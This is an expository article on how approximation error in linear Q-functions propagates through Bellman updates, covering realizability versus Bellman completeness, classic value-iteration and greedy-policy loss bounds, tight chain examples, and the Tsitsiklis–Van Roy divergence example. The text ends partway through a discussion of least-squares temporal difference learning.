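# Linear Q-functions under misspecification: how approximation error carries into value estimates

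## Linear Q-functions and the ways they can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is machine learning for choosing actions over time, where each action brings an immediate reward and also changes the situation in which the next choice is made. Many of its methods estimate the Q-function (or action-value function), which gives the total reward to expect from then on for each action available in each situation. Most problems have too many situations to store a number for each one. Jamieson, in the University of Washington lecture slides *Linear Function Approximation*, puts the count for Atari video games at about 10^60,000. The learner therefore chooses a formula with a modest number of adjustable weights and fits those instead. The simplest such formula is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that a fixed rule computes from the situation and the action.

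The true Q-function is almost never exactly linear in the chosen features, a problem statisticians call misspecification. In ordinary curve-fitting it does little harm, because the fitted curve ends up roughly as far off as the best curve available. In reinforcement learning, the estimate feeds back into its own training targets, so a small misfit can grow much larger. Theorists have studied how much it can grow, and under which conditions, since the 1990s.

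### States, actions and values

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s (usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1), and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random.

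There are two usual ways to add up rewards over many steps. The first uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. If each reward is at most 1, the total is at most 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The textbook draft *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a walker who receives a reward of 1 on reaching a goal. If the policy needs n steps to get there, the starting state has value γ^n, so faster policies have higher value. The second way ends the episode after a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon, with no discount and a separate Q-function for each step. Results for one convention usually carry over to the other, with 1/(1−γ) in place of H.

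Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. Q*(s, a) is the largest expected total that any policy can reach from the same start. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a single deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal from every state. This is the greedy policy for Q*, which takes the action with the largest Q* value in each state. An agent that knows Q* can therefore act optimally without a model of the transitions, which is why so much work goes into estimating Q*.

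Both functions satisfy a consistency condition: the worth of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever it leads. Turning the condition into an operation on arbitrary guesses gives the two Bellman operators. For any guess Q,

(T^π Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, π(s′)) ]

(T Q)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

where E averages over the next state s′. Q^π is the only function that T^π leaves unchanged (its fixed point), and Q* is the only function that T leaves unchanged.

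The operators have a property on which nearly all the theory rests. Measure the distance between two guesses by the maximum norm ‖Q − Q′‖∞, the largest absolute difference over all state-action pairs. Then

‖TQ − TQ′‖∞ ≤ γ ‖Q − Q′‖∞

and T^π obeys the same inequality. Suppose Q and Q′ differ by at most 1 everywhere. If the best action under Q has value x, then Q′ gives that same action at least x − 1, so the maximum of Q′ is at least x − 1 as well; by symmetry the two maxima differ by at most 1. Averaging over next states cannot stretch this difference, the rewards cancel, and the discount shrinks what remains by γ. (For T^π there is no maximum and the argument is shorter still.) Mathematicians call such an operator a contraction.

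Value iteration, which applies T repeatedly, therefore converges to Q* from any starting guess. With γ = 0.9 and a starting guess of zero, the initial error is at most 10, and 44 applications bring it below 0.1. These results hold for a table with one entry per state-action pair, where the learner can write down TQ exactly.

### Weighted sums of features

A linear Q-function replaces the table with a formula. A feature map φ assigns a list of d numbers to each pair (s, a), and the estimate is the weighted sum φ(s, a)·θ, where θ is a list of d weights. Stacking the feature lists as rows gives a matrix Φ with one row per state-action pair and d columns, so the estimates for all pairs are Φθ. The linear class is the set of all functions Φθ as θ varies. The features might be polynomials of some measurements, or the output of a neural network that the learner no longer trains. With one indicator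 feature per pair, the class contains every function of (s, a), which is the tabular case.

A linear Q-function can be unable to represent the true values even with one state and two actions. Suppose a single feature equals 1 for action A and 2 for action B, and both actions have true value 1. With weight θ, the predictions are θ and 2θ, and no θ makes both equal to 1.

The best θ depends on how we measure error. The worst error is smallest when the shortfall on A equals the excess on B, so 1 − θ = 2θ − 1 and θ = 2/3. The predictions are then 2/3 and 4/3, each off by 1/3, so the uniform approximation error, ε, is 1/3. Least squares instead minimises (θ − 1)² + (2θ − 1)², which gives θ = 3/5, with predictions 0.6 and 1.2 and errors 0.4 and 0.2. Its worst error is a fifth larger than ε.

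Least squares looks worse only because the maximum norm is not the quantity it minimises. That quantity is a weighted average: for a distribution μ over state-action pairs, usually the one that produced the data, ‖v‖_μ is the square root of the μ-average of v². In this norm, with equal weight on A and B, the least-squares fit has error 0.316 and the fit with θ = 2/3 has error 0.333. The least-squares weights have a closed form,

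θ = (Φᵀ D Φ)⁻¹ Φᵀ D Q

where D is the diagonal matrix with the probabilities μ on its diagonal. In the example Φᵀ D Φ is 2.5 and Φᵀ D Q is 1.5, hence 3/5. Replacing Q by Φθ with these weights is the least-squares projection of Q onto the class.

The fit depends heavily on how the data are weighted. If 90 per cent of the data concern action A, least squares gives θ ≈ 0.846. The error on A falls to 0.15 and the average error falls to 0.26, but the error on B rises to 0.69, more than twice the best achievable worst case. Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023) make the case for each norm in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*. The weighted norm counts only errors on states that occur in the data, which is a natural standard for a fit. The maximum norm gives guarantees that hold for any distribution, which are needed when the estimate is part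 of a larger procedure that may visit other states.

Every fit above overstates the value of the action it ranks higher, giving 1.2, 4/3 or 1.69 when the true value is 1. The Bellman target for a state one step earlier uses this maximum, so even in this toy problem the error carries back to that state.

### What "almost linear" can mean

A theorem about nearly linear problems has to specify which object is nearly linear. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) distinguish near-linearity of Q*, of Q^π for all policies, and of the transitions and rewards in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Brantley and Kakade rank a similar set of assumptions by how hard learning remains under each, in an "assumption ladder" from *RL with Linear Features*, their slides for a Harvard course. The table gives four of these assumptions, weakest at the top.

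| Nearly linear object | Precise form | Other rows that follow |
|---|---|---|
| The optimal Q-function | some Φθ lies within ε of Q* in the maximum norm | none |
| The Q-function of every policy | for each π, some Φθ lies within ε of Q^π | near-linear Q* |
| Bellman updates of the class | for each θ, some Φθ′ lies within ε_BE of TΦθ | near-linear Q* |
| Transitions and rewards | P(s′ given s, a) ≈ φ(s, a)·ψ(s′) and r(s, a) ≈ φ(s, a)·θ_r | all of the above |

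When ε is 0 in the row for Q*, the problem is realizable, meaning that the class contains Q*. The inherent Bellman error, ε_BE, is the largest distance, over all members Q of the class, from TQ to the nearest member. If it is 0, the class is Bellman complete, and an algorithm can apply T repeatedly without leaving the class. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* (Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues, 2020) considers only those Q whose weights give predictions within a fixed bound, since otherwise the largest distance could easily be infinite.

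Some of the implications are quick. Q* is itself the Q-function of a policy, the optimal one, so an assumption on every policy covers it. Completeness covers it too, by an argument that Jamieson puts in one line: start from the zero function, which belongs to every linear class, and keep applying T. Each result stays in the class, and with horizon H the process reaches Q* after H applications. (If ε_BE is small but positive, each application adds at most ε_BE to the gap, so Q* lies within H·ε_BE of the class.)

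The row for transitions and rewards describes a linear Markov decision process when the equalities are exact, a much stronger condition than those in the other rows. The expected value of any function V at the next state is the sum over s′ of φ(s, a)·ψ(s′)V(s′). Since φ(s, a) comes out of the sum, this expected value is linear in the features, as is the reward. The Bellman operators therefore map every function into the class, even functions far from linear. If the equalities hold only approximately, with the rewards off by at most ζ and the transition probabilities by at most ζ in total absolute difference, the update of a function with values between −B and B is within ζ(1 + γB) of the class.

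None of these implications holds in reverse. Zanette and colleagues describe a walker on a line who can step left, step right or stay. Rewards lie only at the two ends, and the walker has just enough time to reach one of them by walking straight there. Two features, one for an unbroken walk to the right and one for an unbroken walk to the left, make the class Bellman complete. But two features cannot describe the transitions, because the policy "always stay" alone has the identity as its transition matrix, and the rank of that matrix grows with the length of the line.

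#### Why a good fit to Q* is not enough

The gap between realizability and completeness causes most of the difficulty in this field, and a single feature is enough to expose it. Let d = 1 and let the one feature be Q* itself. Realizability holds perfectly, with θ = 1. Now apply T to some other member of the class, θQ* with θ ≥ 0. Since Q* equals r plus the discounted expected maximum of Q*, a line of algebra gives

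T(θQ*) = θQ* + (1 − θ) r

The right-hand side now contains the reward function r, which is generally not a multiple of Q*. The updated function therefore lies outside the class for every θ except 1, at a distance proportional to |1 − θ|. An accurate fit at Q* does not bound this distance, because the assumption does not involve r.

*When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) gives a general version, showing that for a linear class that contains the true function, the error in representing Bellman updates always grows linearly with the distance from the true function. The growth rate measures how incomplete the problem is, and a rate of zero means completeness. The error shrinks to zero as the estimate approaches the true function, but an algorithm usually starts far from it, and whether it gets there depends on the effect of the updates it makes along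 the way.

Brantley and Kakade call the mistaken expectation an "intuition trap". In supervised learning, where each example comes with its correct label, learning a linear target in d dimensions takes on the order of d samples. But fitted value iteration solves a sequence of regressions, and the target of each one contains the learner's previous estimate. When Q* is linear, the target is guaranteed to be linear only if that previous estimate was already Q*.

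#### Where the ladder forks

Brantley and Kakade place completeness one level above linearity of every Q^π. This ordering is reasonable as a ranking of difficulty, but Zanette and colleagues prove with two small examples that it is not a chain of implications.

In the first of them, two corridors, each with one available action per state, lead to final rooms where the agent chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. The single feature equals 1 everywhere in both corridors, so no function in the class can distinguish them. The class is still complete under T, because the maximum over the final choice is the same in both rooms. But a policy can choose the reward of 1 at the end of one corridor and the reward of 0 at the end of the other. Its Q-function is then 1 along one corridor and 0 along the other, which no weight can produce.

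The reverse example has no rewards. Each state in a chain has two actions, with features −1 and +1, and both lead to the same next state. Every policy's Q-function is therefore zero, which the class contains. But with weight θ, the larger of the two predictions is |θ|, so the Bellman update without discounting assigns |θ| to both actions. The class can only assign them opposite values, so its nearest member to the update is the zero function, at distance |θ|.

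*The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates that neither assumption implies the other. It also distinguishes completeness under T from the stricter condition that the class is closed under T^π for every policy π, which implies completeness under T.

In the rewardless chain with no features, the class contains only the zero function, which T maps to itself, so the class is complete. Adding the ±1 feature destroys completeness. Jiang and Xie (2025) stress the practical consequence in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. A statistician with a poor fit can enlarge the class and expect the best fit to improve or at least get no worse. Here, enlarging the class can shrink ε but can also raise ε_BE, so neither enlarging nor shrinking the class is guaranteed to help.

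Some analyses bound the misfit only for the Bellman updates that the algorithm performs, rather than for the worst case over the whole class. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) does this for agents that are penalized for straying from a reference policy. This condition is weaker but harder to check beforehand, since the updates depend on the data. The estimator in *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models* (2026) uses neural networks instead of linear functions, and its approximation term depends only on the distance from the class to Q\*, not on how well the class fits Bellman updates. Which misspecification condition matters therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the problem.

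### Approximation error and sampling error

A learner has only a finite number of noisy transitions and rewards, not Φᵀ D Q or the operator T themselves, so its estimates also contain sampling error. In the example with actions A and B, suppose the learner observes each true value N times with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The least-squares weight then has mean 3/5 and standard deviation 1/√(5N), which is 0.1 for N = 20 and 0.01 for N = 2,000. More data shrinks the sampling error, but the approximation error remains, because the mean stays at 3/5 and the prediction for A is still 0.4 too low on average.

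Amortila and colleagues write the split as an inequality, for the value function of a fixed policy:

error of the estimate ≤ (approximation factor) × (error of the best linear fit) + (statistical error)

The statistical error tends to zero as the data grow, leaving only the product. In plain linear regression, the factor is 1 when the error is measured in the norm that least squares minimises.

Full reinforcement learning algorithms show the same division. Under Bellman completeness, Agarwal and colleagues prove that regression at well-chosen state-action pairs gives an error per Bellman update that falls as 1/√N, so a learner with a simulator can reach any accuracy by drawing enough samples. This is no longer true when the inherent Bellman error ε_BE is positive. Zanette and colleagues bound their algorithm's regret, the total reward it loses over K episodes compared with the optimal policy.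 One term of the bound grows as √K, so the loss per episode from sampling noise tends to zero. The other is proportional to ε_BE·K, which adds a constant loss per episode to the bound. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) also finds a term proportional to ε_BE·K, for problems in which part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions.

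How such bounds depend on d is a separate question. The more basic one is how large the approximation factor can be when the Bellman operator is involved. For actions A and B, the least-squares estimate has a worst error of 0.4, which is 1.2 times the best possible 1/3, but that was a single regression on true values. In a problem with many steps, each regression takes its targets from the one before. Let δ be the error of the resulting estimate. How large can δ be if we know only that some linear function lies within ε of the truth?

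## The first bounds: a uniform error at every Bellman update, 1994 to 2013

The earliest bounds on δ start from an assumption about the algorithm, and the linear class does not appear in them at all. Suppose a learner runs value iteration but computes each Bellman update inexactly, with an error of at most ε at every state-action pair. In this literature ε is the error of a single update, which is a different quantity from the distance between Q* and the nearest linear function. One step then reads

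Q_{k+1} = TQ_k + e_{k+1}, with ‖e_{k+1}‖∞ ≤ ε

Since T leaves Q* unchanged and shrinks distances by γ,

‖Q_{k+1} − Q*‖∞ ≤ ‖TQ_k − TQ*‖∞ + ε ≤ γ‖Q_k − Q*‖∞ + ε

Each update multiplies the old error by γ and adds at most ε of new error. After k updates, the initial error has been multiplied by γ^k and the new errors have contributed at most ε(1 + γ + … + γ^{k−1}). As k grows, the first part tends to 0 and the second to at most ε/(1−γ), so the value error δ is at most ε/(1−γ) in the limit. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, prove the same inequality for the state value V(s), the largest Q-value in state s.

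With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, values can reach 100 and the value error tends to at most 1. That is a hundred times the error of one update, but only one per cent of the largest possible value. Starting from the zero function, the learner needs 917 updates to bring the initial error below 0.01. The value error tends to exactly ε/(1−γ) if every update is too high by ε everywhere, because the estimate then settles at Q* + ε/(1−γ).

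### Bellman residuals

A learner can in principle measure how far its estimate Q is from satisfying the Bellman equation, even though it does not know Q* and so cannot measure the value error directly. This gap, ‖TQ − Q‖∞, is the Bellman residual, and two short inequalities relate it to the value error.

If Q lies within δ of Q*, then

‖TQ − Q‖∞ ≤ ‖TQ − TQ*‖∞ + ‖Q* − Q‖∞ ≤ (1+γ)δ

In the other direction, let the residual be ρ. Then

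‖Q − Q*‖∞ ≤ ‖Q − TQ‖∞ + ‖TQ − TQ*‖∞ ≤ ρ + γ‖Q − Q*‖∞

and moving the last term to the left gives ‖Q − Q*‖∞ ≤ ρ/(1−γ). Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, credit this inequality to a 1971 paper by Porteus.

When γ = 0.99, an accurate estimate always has a small residual, at most 1.99 times its error, but an estimate's error can be 100 times its residual. For example, adding a constant c to Q* produces a residual of (1−γ)c, so an estimate that is too high by 1 everywhere has a residual of 0.01.

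Together they give a guarantee for linear classes. If some Φθ lies within ε of Q*, its residual is at most (1+γ)ε. The smallest residual in the class is no larger, so the member that attains it lies within (1+γ)ε/(1−γ) of Q*, which is 199ε at γ = 0.99. A good linear fit to Q* is therefore enough, up to that factor, for a learner that can compute TΦθ exactly at every state-action pair and minimise the largest gap between TΦθ and Φθ. Value iteration does not do this minimisation, and a learner with only sampled transitions cannot compute the gap.

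### The cost of acting greedily

A learner usually estimates Q to find a good policy. In the early 1990s several programs that approximated their value functions worked well, including a backgammon player, but researchers worried that small errors might lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. Singh and Yee addressed this worry in a short note. They attribute the main bound to a 1987 textbook by Bertsekas, sharpen its constant by a factor of γ and extend it to Q-functions.

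Let Q̂ lie within δ of Q*, and let π be the greedy policy for Q̂. In some state s, let a be an optimal action and b the action that π takes. Q̂ rates b at least as highly as a, and each rating is off by at most δ, so

Q*(s, b) ≥ Q̂(s, b) − δ ≥ Q̂(s, a) − δ ≥ Q*(s, a) − 2δ

Choosing b once, and acting optimally from then on, costs at most 2δ. But the agent will go on acting greedily. Write L(s) for its total loss from state s, the optimal value minus the value of π. This loss is the cost of the current choice plus the discounted loss from the next state:

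L(s) ≤ 2δ + γ·E[L(s′)]

If L is the largest loss at any state, the loss at the next state is at most L, so L ≤ 2δ + γL, and hence L ≤ 2δ/(1−γ). The agent can make a mistake worth 2δ at every step, and the bound is the discounted sum of these mistakes.

One state is enough to attain this bound. Let action A pay 0.02 and action B pay nothing, with both returning to the same state, and let γ = 0.99. Then Q* is 2 for A and 1.98 for B. Let the linear class have a single feature, equal to 1 for both actions. Its best fit is 1.99 for both, with an error of 0.01, so a greedy policy can choose either action. If it always chooses B, it collects 0 where the optimal policy collects 2, a loss of 200 times the approximation error. None of this loss comes from regression or bootstrapping, because the learner already has the best linear fit to Q*.

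Singh and Yee's main theorem concerns state values and has a slightly smaller constant, 2γδ/(1−γ). The constant is smaller because an agent with an estimate of V* compares actions by computing r + γ·E[V(s′)] with a known model, which multiplies the error by γ. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* prove both versions and add a term for agents that cannot maximise exactly over actions. If the chosen action falls short of the best one by η in the agent's own estimate, the state-value bound grows by η/(1−γ).

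These are worst cases over all problems, and the loss can be far smaller in a particular problem. The chain of inequalities shows that b is within 2δ of optimal, so the greedy policy is optimal if the best action in every state beats every non-optimal one by more than 2δ. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) treats the analogous property for continuous actions, which is the rate at which Q* falls away from its peak. If Q* falls quadratically and the estimation error varies in proportion to the distance between actions, the loss from one greedy choice is on the order of that error squared.

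A good policy does not require accurate values. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025) points out that greedy behaviour depends only on how the estimate ranks the actions in each state, so a function class with no accurate member may still contain one whose greedy policy is optimal. The bound therefore gives a sufficient condition for good behaviour, but we can infer little about a given problem when that condition fails.

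Singh and Yee also warn that a policy with a small loss can still behave badly. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, with γ = 0.9. The optimal value at the start is 0.9^50, or about 0.005, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only about 0.005.

### A bound of 198 on a loss of at most 100

Approximate value iteration yields a value error of ε/(1−γ), and greedy action multiplies a value error by up to 2γ/(1−γ). Together they give the classic bound on the policy loss:

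‖V* − V^π‖∞ ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)² (in the limit of many updates)

This bound is for state values and a known model. A learner that acts directly on Q_k has no discounted look-ahead step to shrink the last update's error, so the same argument gives a bound of 2ε/(1−γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 198 for state values and 200 for Q-functions. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so every policy satisfies the bound and it is vacuous. The greedy policy may still be good, but the bound doesn't guarantee it. The formula does show how much accuracy would be enough. The bound drops below 100 when ε is less than about 0.005, and it guarantees a loss of at most 1 when ε is below 0.00005, or one part in twenty thousand of the reward range. The discount affects the bound even more. At γ = 0.9, the same ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 1.8, against a largest possible value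 of 10.

Scherrer and Lesner showed that the constant in this bound cannot be improved, so a crude proof does not explain why the bound is vacuous. They note that people commonly took it to be too conservative for practice.

### An example that attains the bound

Their example is a chain of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had used in 1996 for a different algorithm. State 1 only loops to itself, with reward 0. In any other state i, the agent can move down to i − 1 with reward 0, or stay put with reward −2ε(γ − γ^i)/(1−γ). The optimal policy always moves down, so V* is 0 in every state.

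Value iteration starts from the exact value function, V = 0. At update k, the error is −ε at state k, +ε at state k + 1 and zero elsewhere. After the first update, the estimated values of states 1 and 2 are therefore −ε and +ε. In state 2, moving to state 1 is worth −γε, and staying is worth the penalty of −2γε plus a discounted future value of γε, which is also −γε. Because the two actions tie, a greedy policy may stay in state 2 and incur the penalty at every step.

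The next update passes these errors one state up the chain, discounted by γ, and adds new ones of the same signs. State 2 is then undervalued by (1 + γ)ε and state 3 is overvalued by the same amount, which creates a tie at state 3, where the penalty is larger. After k updates, the two opposite errors have size ε(1 − γ^k)/(1−γ), which approaches the limit for value errors as k grows, and they sit in neighbouring states that the agent has to compare. The agent incurs a penalty of roughly twice that size at every step, and the loss tends to 2γε/(1−γ)².

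For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 the penalties approach 1.98, which is too large for rewards between 0 and 1. But a chain of 70 states is enough to show the effect. Its largest penalty is 0.99, so adding 1 to every reward puts them all between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of any policies. A greedy policy after 69 updates can then stay in state 70 and lose 99 of the 100 available in discounted return. So although the bound is vacuous at these values, the true worst-case loss is almost as large as a loss can be.

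It is less clear how much this should worry a practitioner. The errors move up the chain in step with the algorithm, always with the most harmful sign, and the example does not derive them from features or a fitting procedure. The policy also loses value from only one state. From the other 69, it moves down to state 1 and loses nothing, so the average loss over a uniformly random start is about 1.4. This is one reason later analyses measure errors and losses as averages.

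The constant also depends on the estimates continuing to change. If they settle, so that Q_{k+1} = Q_k, the residual of the settled estimate Q is at most ε. For its own greedy policy π, TQ and T^πQ are the same function, so the residual conversion applies twice and places Q within ε/(1−γ) of both Q* and Q^π. The loss is therefore at most 2ε/(1−γ), which is 2 in the running example, down from 200. In the chain, the residual grows towards (1+γ)ε/(1−γ), or 1.99 in the running example, because the errors keep changing.

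By the same argument, a learner can compute the residual ρ of a finished estimate and bound the loss by 2ρ/(1−γ). Williams and Baird derived bounds of this kind in 1993. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) uses their analysis to evaluate the greedy policies of linear value functions. The residual is a maximum over all states, and there are usually too many to enumerate. The paper's algorithm avoids enumerating them in problems whose states split into variables that interact only locally.

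#### Policy iteration and its different ε

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had built the chain for policy iteration, the other standard way of solving a Markov decision process. Policy iteration evaluates the current policy, switches to the policy that is greedy with respect to the resulting values, and repeats. It needs far fewer rounds than value iteration. For γ = 0.99, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a figure of 5 to 10 rounds, while value iteration takes 459 updates to reduce its error by a factor of 100.

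Policy iteration with evaluation errors has the same limiting bound, 2γε/(1−γ)², but for a different reason. The greedy step never makes the policy worse when evaluation is exact, but an evaluation error of ε can make it worse by up to 2γε/(1−γ). Each round also shrinks the existing gap to the optimal policy by a factor of γ, so the losses add up to at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest loss from one round.

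The two formulas are the same, but they define ε differently. In value iteration, ε is the error of one application of T. In policy iteration, it is the error in the whole value function of a policy. If the learner computes that function by repeated inexact updates, this error may be 1/(1−γ) times the error of one update. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer, 2018) defines ε for value iteration as the largest error minus the smallest, because adding a constant to every value never changes a greedy choice. The bound is then γε/(1−γ)², without the factor of 2. It is no tighter in the worst case, because errors between −0.01 and 0.01 can differ by 0.02.

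### Finite horizons

With a fixed horizon H, the learner works backwards. It sets Q̂_H to zero, and at each step h from H − 1 down to 0 it fits Q̂_h to the Bellman update of Q̂_{h+1}, again with error at most ε. Errors from later steps add up because no discount shrinks them. The total error is at most ε at the last step, 2ε at the one before, and (H−h)ε at step h.

Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, while designing algorithms that return the same policy when run twice on fresh data. They bound the loss of the greedy policy by 2H²ε. The square arises as it does with discounting, because a greedy choice at step h loses at most 2(H−h)ε and an agent makes H such choices. These losses sum to exactly H(H+1)ε, which is 101 for H = 100 and ε = 0.01, again above the largest possible loss.

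Here, though, the square comes only from the proof. At step h + 1, the greedy policy picks the same action that attains the maximum in the Bellman update of Q̂_{h+1}. By backward induction, Q̂_h is therefore within (H−h)ε of both the greedy policy's Q-function and Q*. The agent's loss from the first step is then at most 2Hε, or 2 in the example. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) proves a more general version, in which both the updates and the agent look m steps ahead and the bound falls to 2Hε/m.

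*Sub-Goal Trees* (2020), a paper on goal-reaching problems, gives an example in which the agent loses on the order of H²ε. At each state in a chain, the agent can jump almost to the goal or move to the next state, at the same immediate cost. The estimate wrongly gives every state in the chain a remaining cost of zero, an error of at most (H−h)ε, so the greedy agent goes through the whole chain and its costs add up to about H²ε/2. But backward induction with an error of ε per update could not have produced this estimate, because each update would have included the immediate cost, with an error of only ε on top. The example therefore shows that the loss can be quadratic in H when all we know about the value errors is that they grow linearly with the steps remaining.

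### Cycling through old policies

The finite-horizon loss grows like H, while the discounted loss grows like 1/(1−γ)², even though 1/(1−γ) is the discounted counterpart of H. Scherrer and Lesner attribute the difference to the policies used. Backward induction produces a different policy for each step, while the discounted learner runs its last greedy policy forever.

Their remedy is to keep the last m policies that value iteration produced and cycle through them, newest first. At the first step the agent follows the policy from the latest update, then the one from the update before, and after m steps it starts again. The value estimate fits this policy much better than it fits the last policy alone, because the algorithm built the estimate in just this way, by applying the Bellman operator of each greedy policy in turn. In the limit, the loss is at most

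2γε / ((1−γ)(1−γ^m))

For m = 1 this is the old bound. As m grows, 1 − γ^m tends to 1 and the bound tends to 2γε/(1−γ), so one of the two factors of 1/(1−γ) disappears. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, cycling through 100 policies reduces the bound from 198 to about 3.1, and no number of policies brings it below 1.98.

In the chain, the latest policy makes its mistake in only one state, say state 70, and an agent that repeats this policy forever stays there and incurs the penalty at every step. An agent that cycles through the policies stays in state 70 for one step and incurs the penalty once. The previous policy makes its mistake in state 69, so in state 70 it moves the agent down. When the agent reaches state 69, the cycle has moved on to an older policy whose mistake is further down, so the agent keeps moving and is always one state above the current policy's mistake.

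This takes little memory with a linear Q-function, because storing a policy means storing its d weights. Lesner and Scherrer (2018) describe another option in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, which is to cut the discounted problem off after many steps and solve it by backward induction. With γ = 0.99, cutting at 917 steps changes the values by less than 0.01 and gives a loss of about 2, but it requires storing 917 weight vectors, compared with 100 for cycling.

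Lesner and Scherrer also prove the cycling bound for a family of algorithms that runs from value iteration to policy iteration, and show that it is tight by constructing a problem that attains it for every cycle length. In that problem, the wrong action moves the agent forward along the chain by exactly as far as the other policies in the cycle move it back, so the agent makes the same mistake at the start of every cycle.

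Scherrer draws a surprising comparison from the improved constant. Evaluating one fixed policy with inexact updates leaves an error of up to ε/(1−γ), so in these worst-case terms, finding a near-optimal policy that changes over time is no harder than estimating the value of a given policy. The extra factor comes from requiring a single policy for all steps, even though a single policy is enough when the values are exact.

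### Where the update error comes from

All these results take ε as given. Singh and Yee acknowledged that there were few theoretical guarantees that learning with function approximation would reach a small error. They had also heard informal reports that such methods could be hard to get working.

For a linear class, the best fit to a Bellman update has an error of at most ε_BE, the inherent Bellman error. If the learner always found that fit, ε_BE could replace ε in each bound. But ε_BE can be large even when Q* is close to the class. In the earlier example, where Q* itself is the only feature, the update error depends on the current estimate, and no fixed ε bounds it.

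Least squares adds another difficulty because it does not control the maximum error. Lesner and Scherrer acknowledge this when they call the maximum-norm assumption a practical limitation. The recursion at the start needs every update to shrink the old error by a factor of γ before adding at most ε. If the regression step multiplies the error by more than 1/γ, it cancels this shrinking, and the estimates are not guaranteed to converge, near Q* or anywhere else.

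## When the fitting step enlarges the error: divergence and projected fixed points, 1995 to 2026

A least-squares fit can have a larger maximum norm than the values it fits. In the earlier example with actions A and B (features 1 and 2) and equal data on both, the true values never exceed 1, but the fit reaches 1.2.

The projection matrix Π = Φ(ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀD turns a target into its least-squares fit. In this example its rows are (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8). The norm ‖Π‖∞ is the largest factor by which Π can multiply the largest absolute value of a target. It equals the largest row sum of absolute entries, here 1.2.

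Projection never increases distances in the weighted norm ‖·‖_μ, because the fit and the remaining error are orthogonal. The Bellman operator is a contraction in the maximum norm. In general, though, projection can increase distances in the maximum norm, and the Bellman operator need not be a contraction in the weighted norm. When a projection follows a Bellman update, we know only that the largest difference between two estimates is multiplied by at most γ‖Π‖∞. In the example this bound is 1.2γ, which exceeds 1 when γ is above 5/6. Bertsekas (2011), in *Approximate policy iteration*, considers this mismatch of norms a major source of difficulty for iterative methods.

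### Two states and one weight

*Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) demonstrates the problem with two states and no decisions. Both states lead to the second state, and every reward is zero, so the true values are zero. The single feature is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, so the weight θ = 0 represents the true values exactly.

Now run fitted Q-iteration (FQI), which repeatedly applies the Bellman operator to the current estimate and refits the result by least squares. If the current weight is θ_t, the estimate for the second state is 2θ_t, and the Bellman update assigns 2γθ_t to both states. With equal weight on the two states, the new weight minimises

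(θ − 2γθ_t)² + (2θ − 2γθ_t)²

which gives θ_{t+1} = (6γ/5)θ_t. For γ = 0.9 the weight grows by 8 per cent each round, and after 100 rounds it is about 2,200 times its starting value. Sampling noise plays no part in this, and the approximation error ε is zero.

The second state's target, 2γθ_t, is smaller than its current estimate, so fitting that state alone would multiply the weight by γ. The first state has the same target but half the feature, so fitting it requires a weight twice as large. Fitting both states together therefore overshoots the second state's target, and the next round computes both targets from that estimate. The class is realizable but not Bellman complete, because the two targets are always equal and the class contains no nonzero function with equal values in the two states.

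In the abstract of an earlier version, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1994) warned that the example also applies to Q-learning and temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each transition, these methods adjust the weights slightly to move the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state. In this example, the average update with step size α multiplies the weight by 1 + α(3γ − 2.5). When γ exceeds 5/6, this factor is above 1 for every positive α, so the weight grows on average however small the steps are.

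### A convergent iteration with a bad answer

Divergence is at least obvious, but the weights can also converge to a much poorer fit than the class allows, as in a 1994 counterexample by Bertsekas that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy describe. The two-state problem behaves this way if the first state gives a reward of ρ > 0 (from here on, ρ denotes this reward, not a Bellman residual). The true values are then ρ and 0. The best linear fit has θ = ρ/3, and its largest error is 2ρ/3.

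If FQI settles, its limit satisfies the projected Bellman equation, Φθ = ΠT^πΦθ, in which the estimate equals the least-squares projection of its own Bellman update. Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) skips the iteration and solves this equation in one step, as d linear equations in the d weights:

ΦᵀD(I − γP^π)Φ θ = ΦᵀD r

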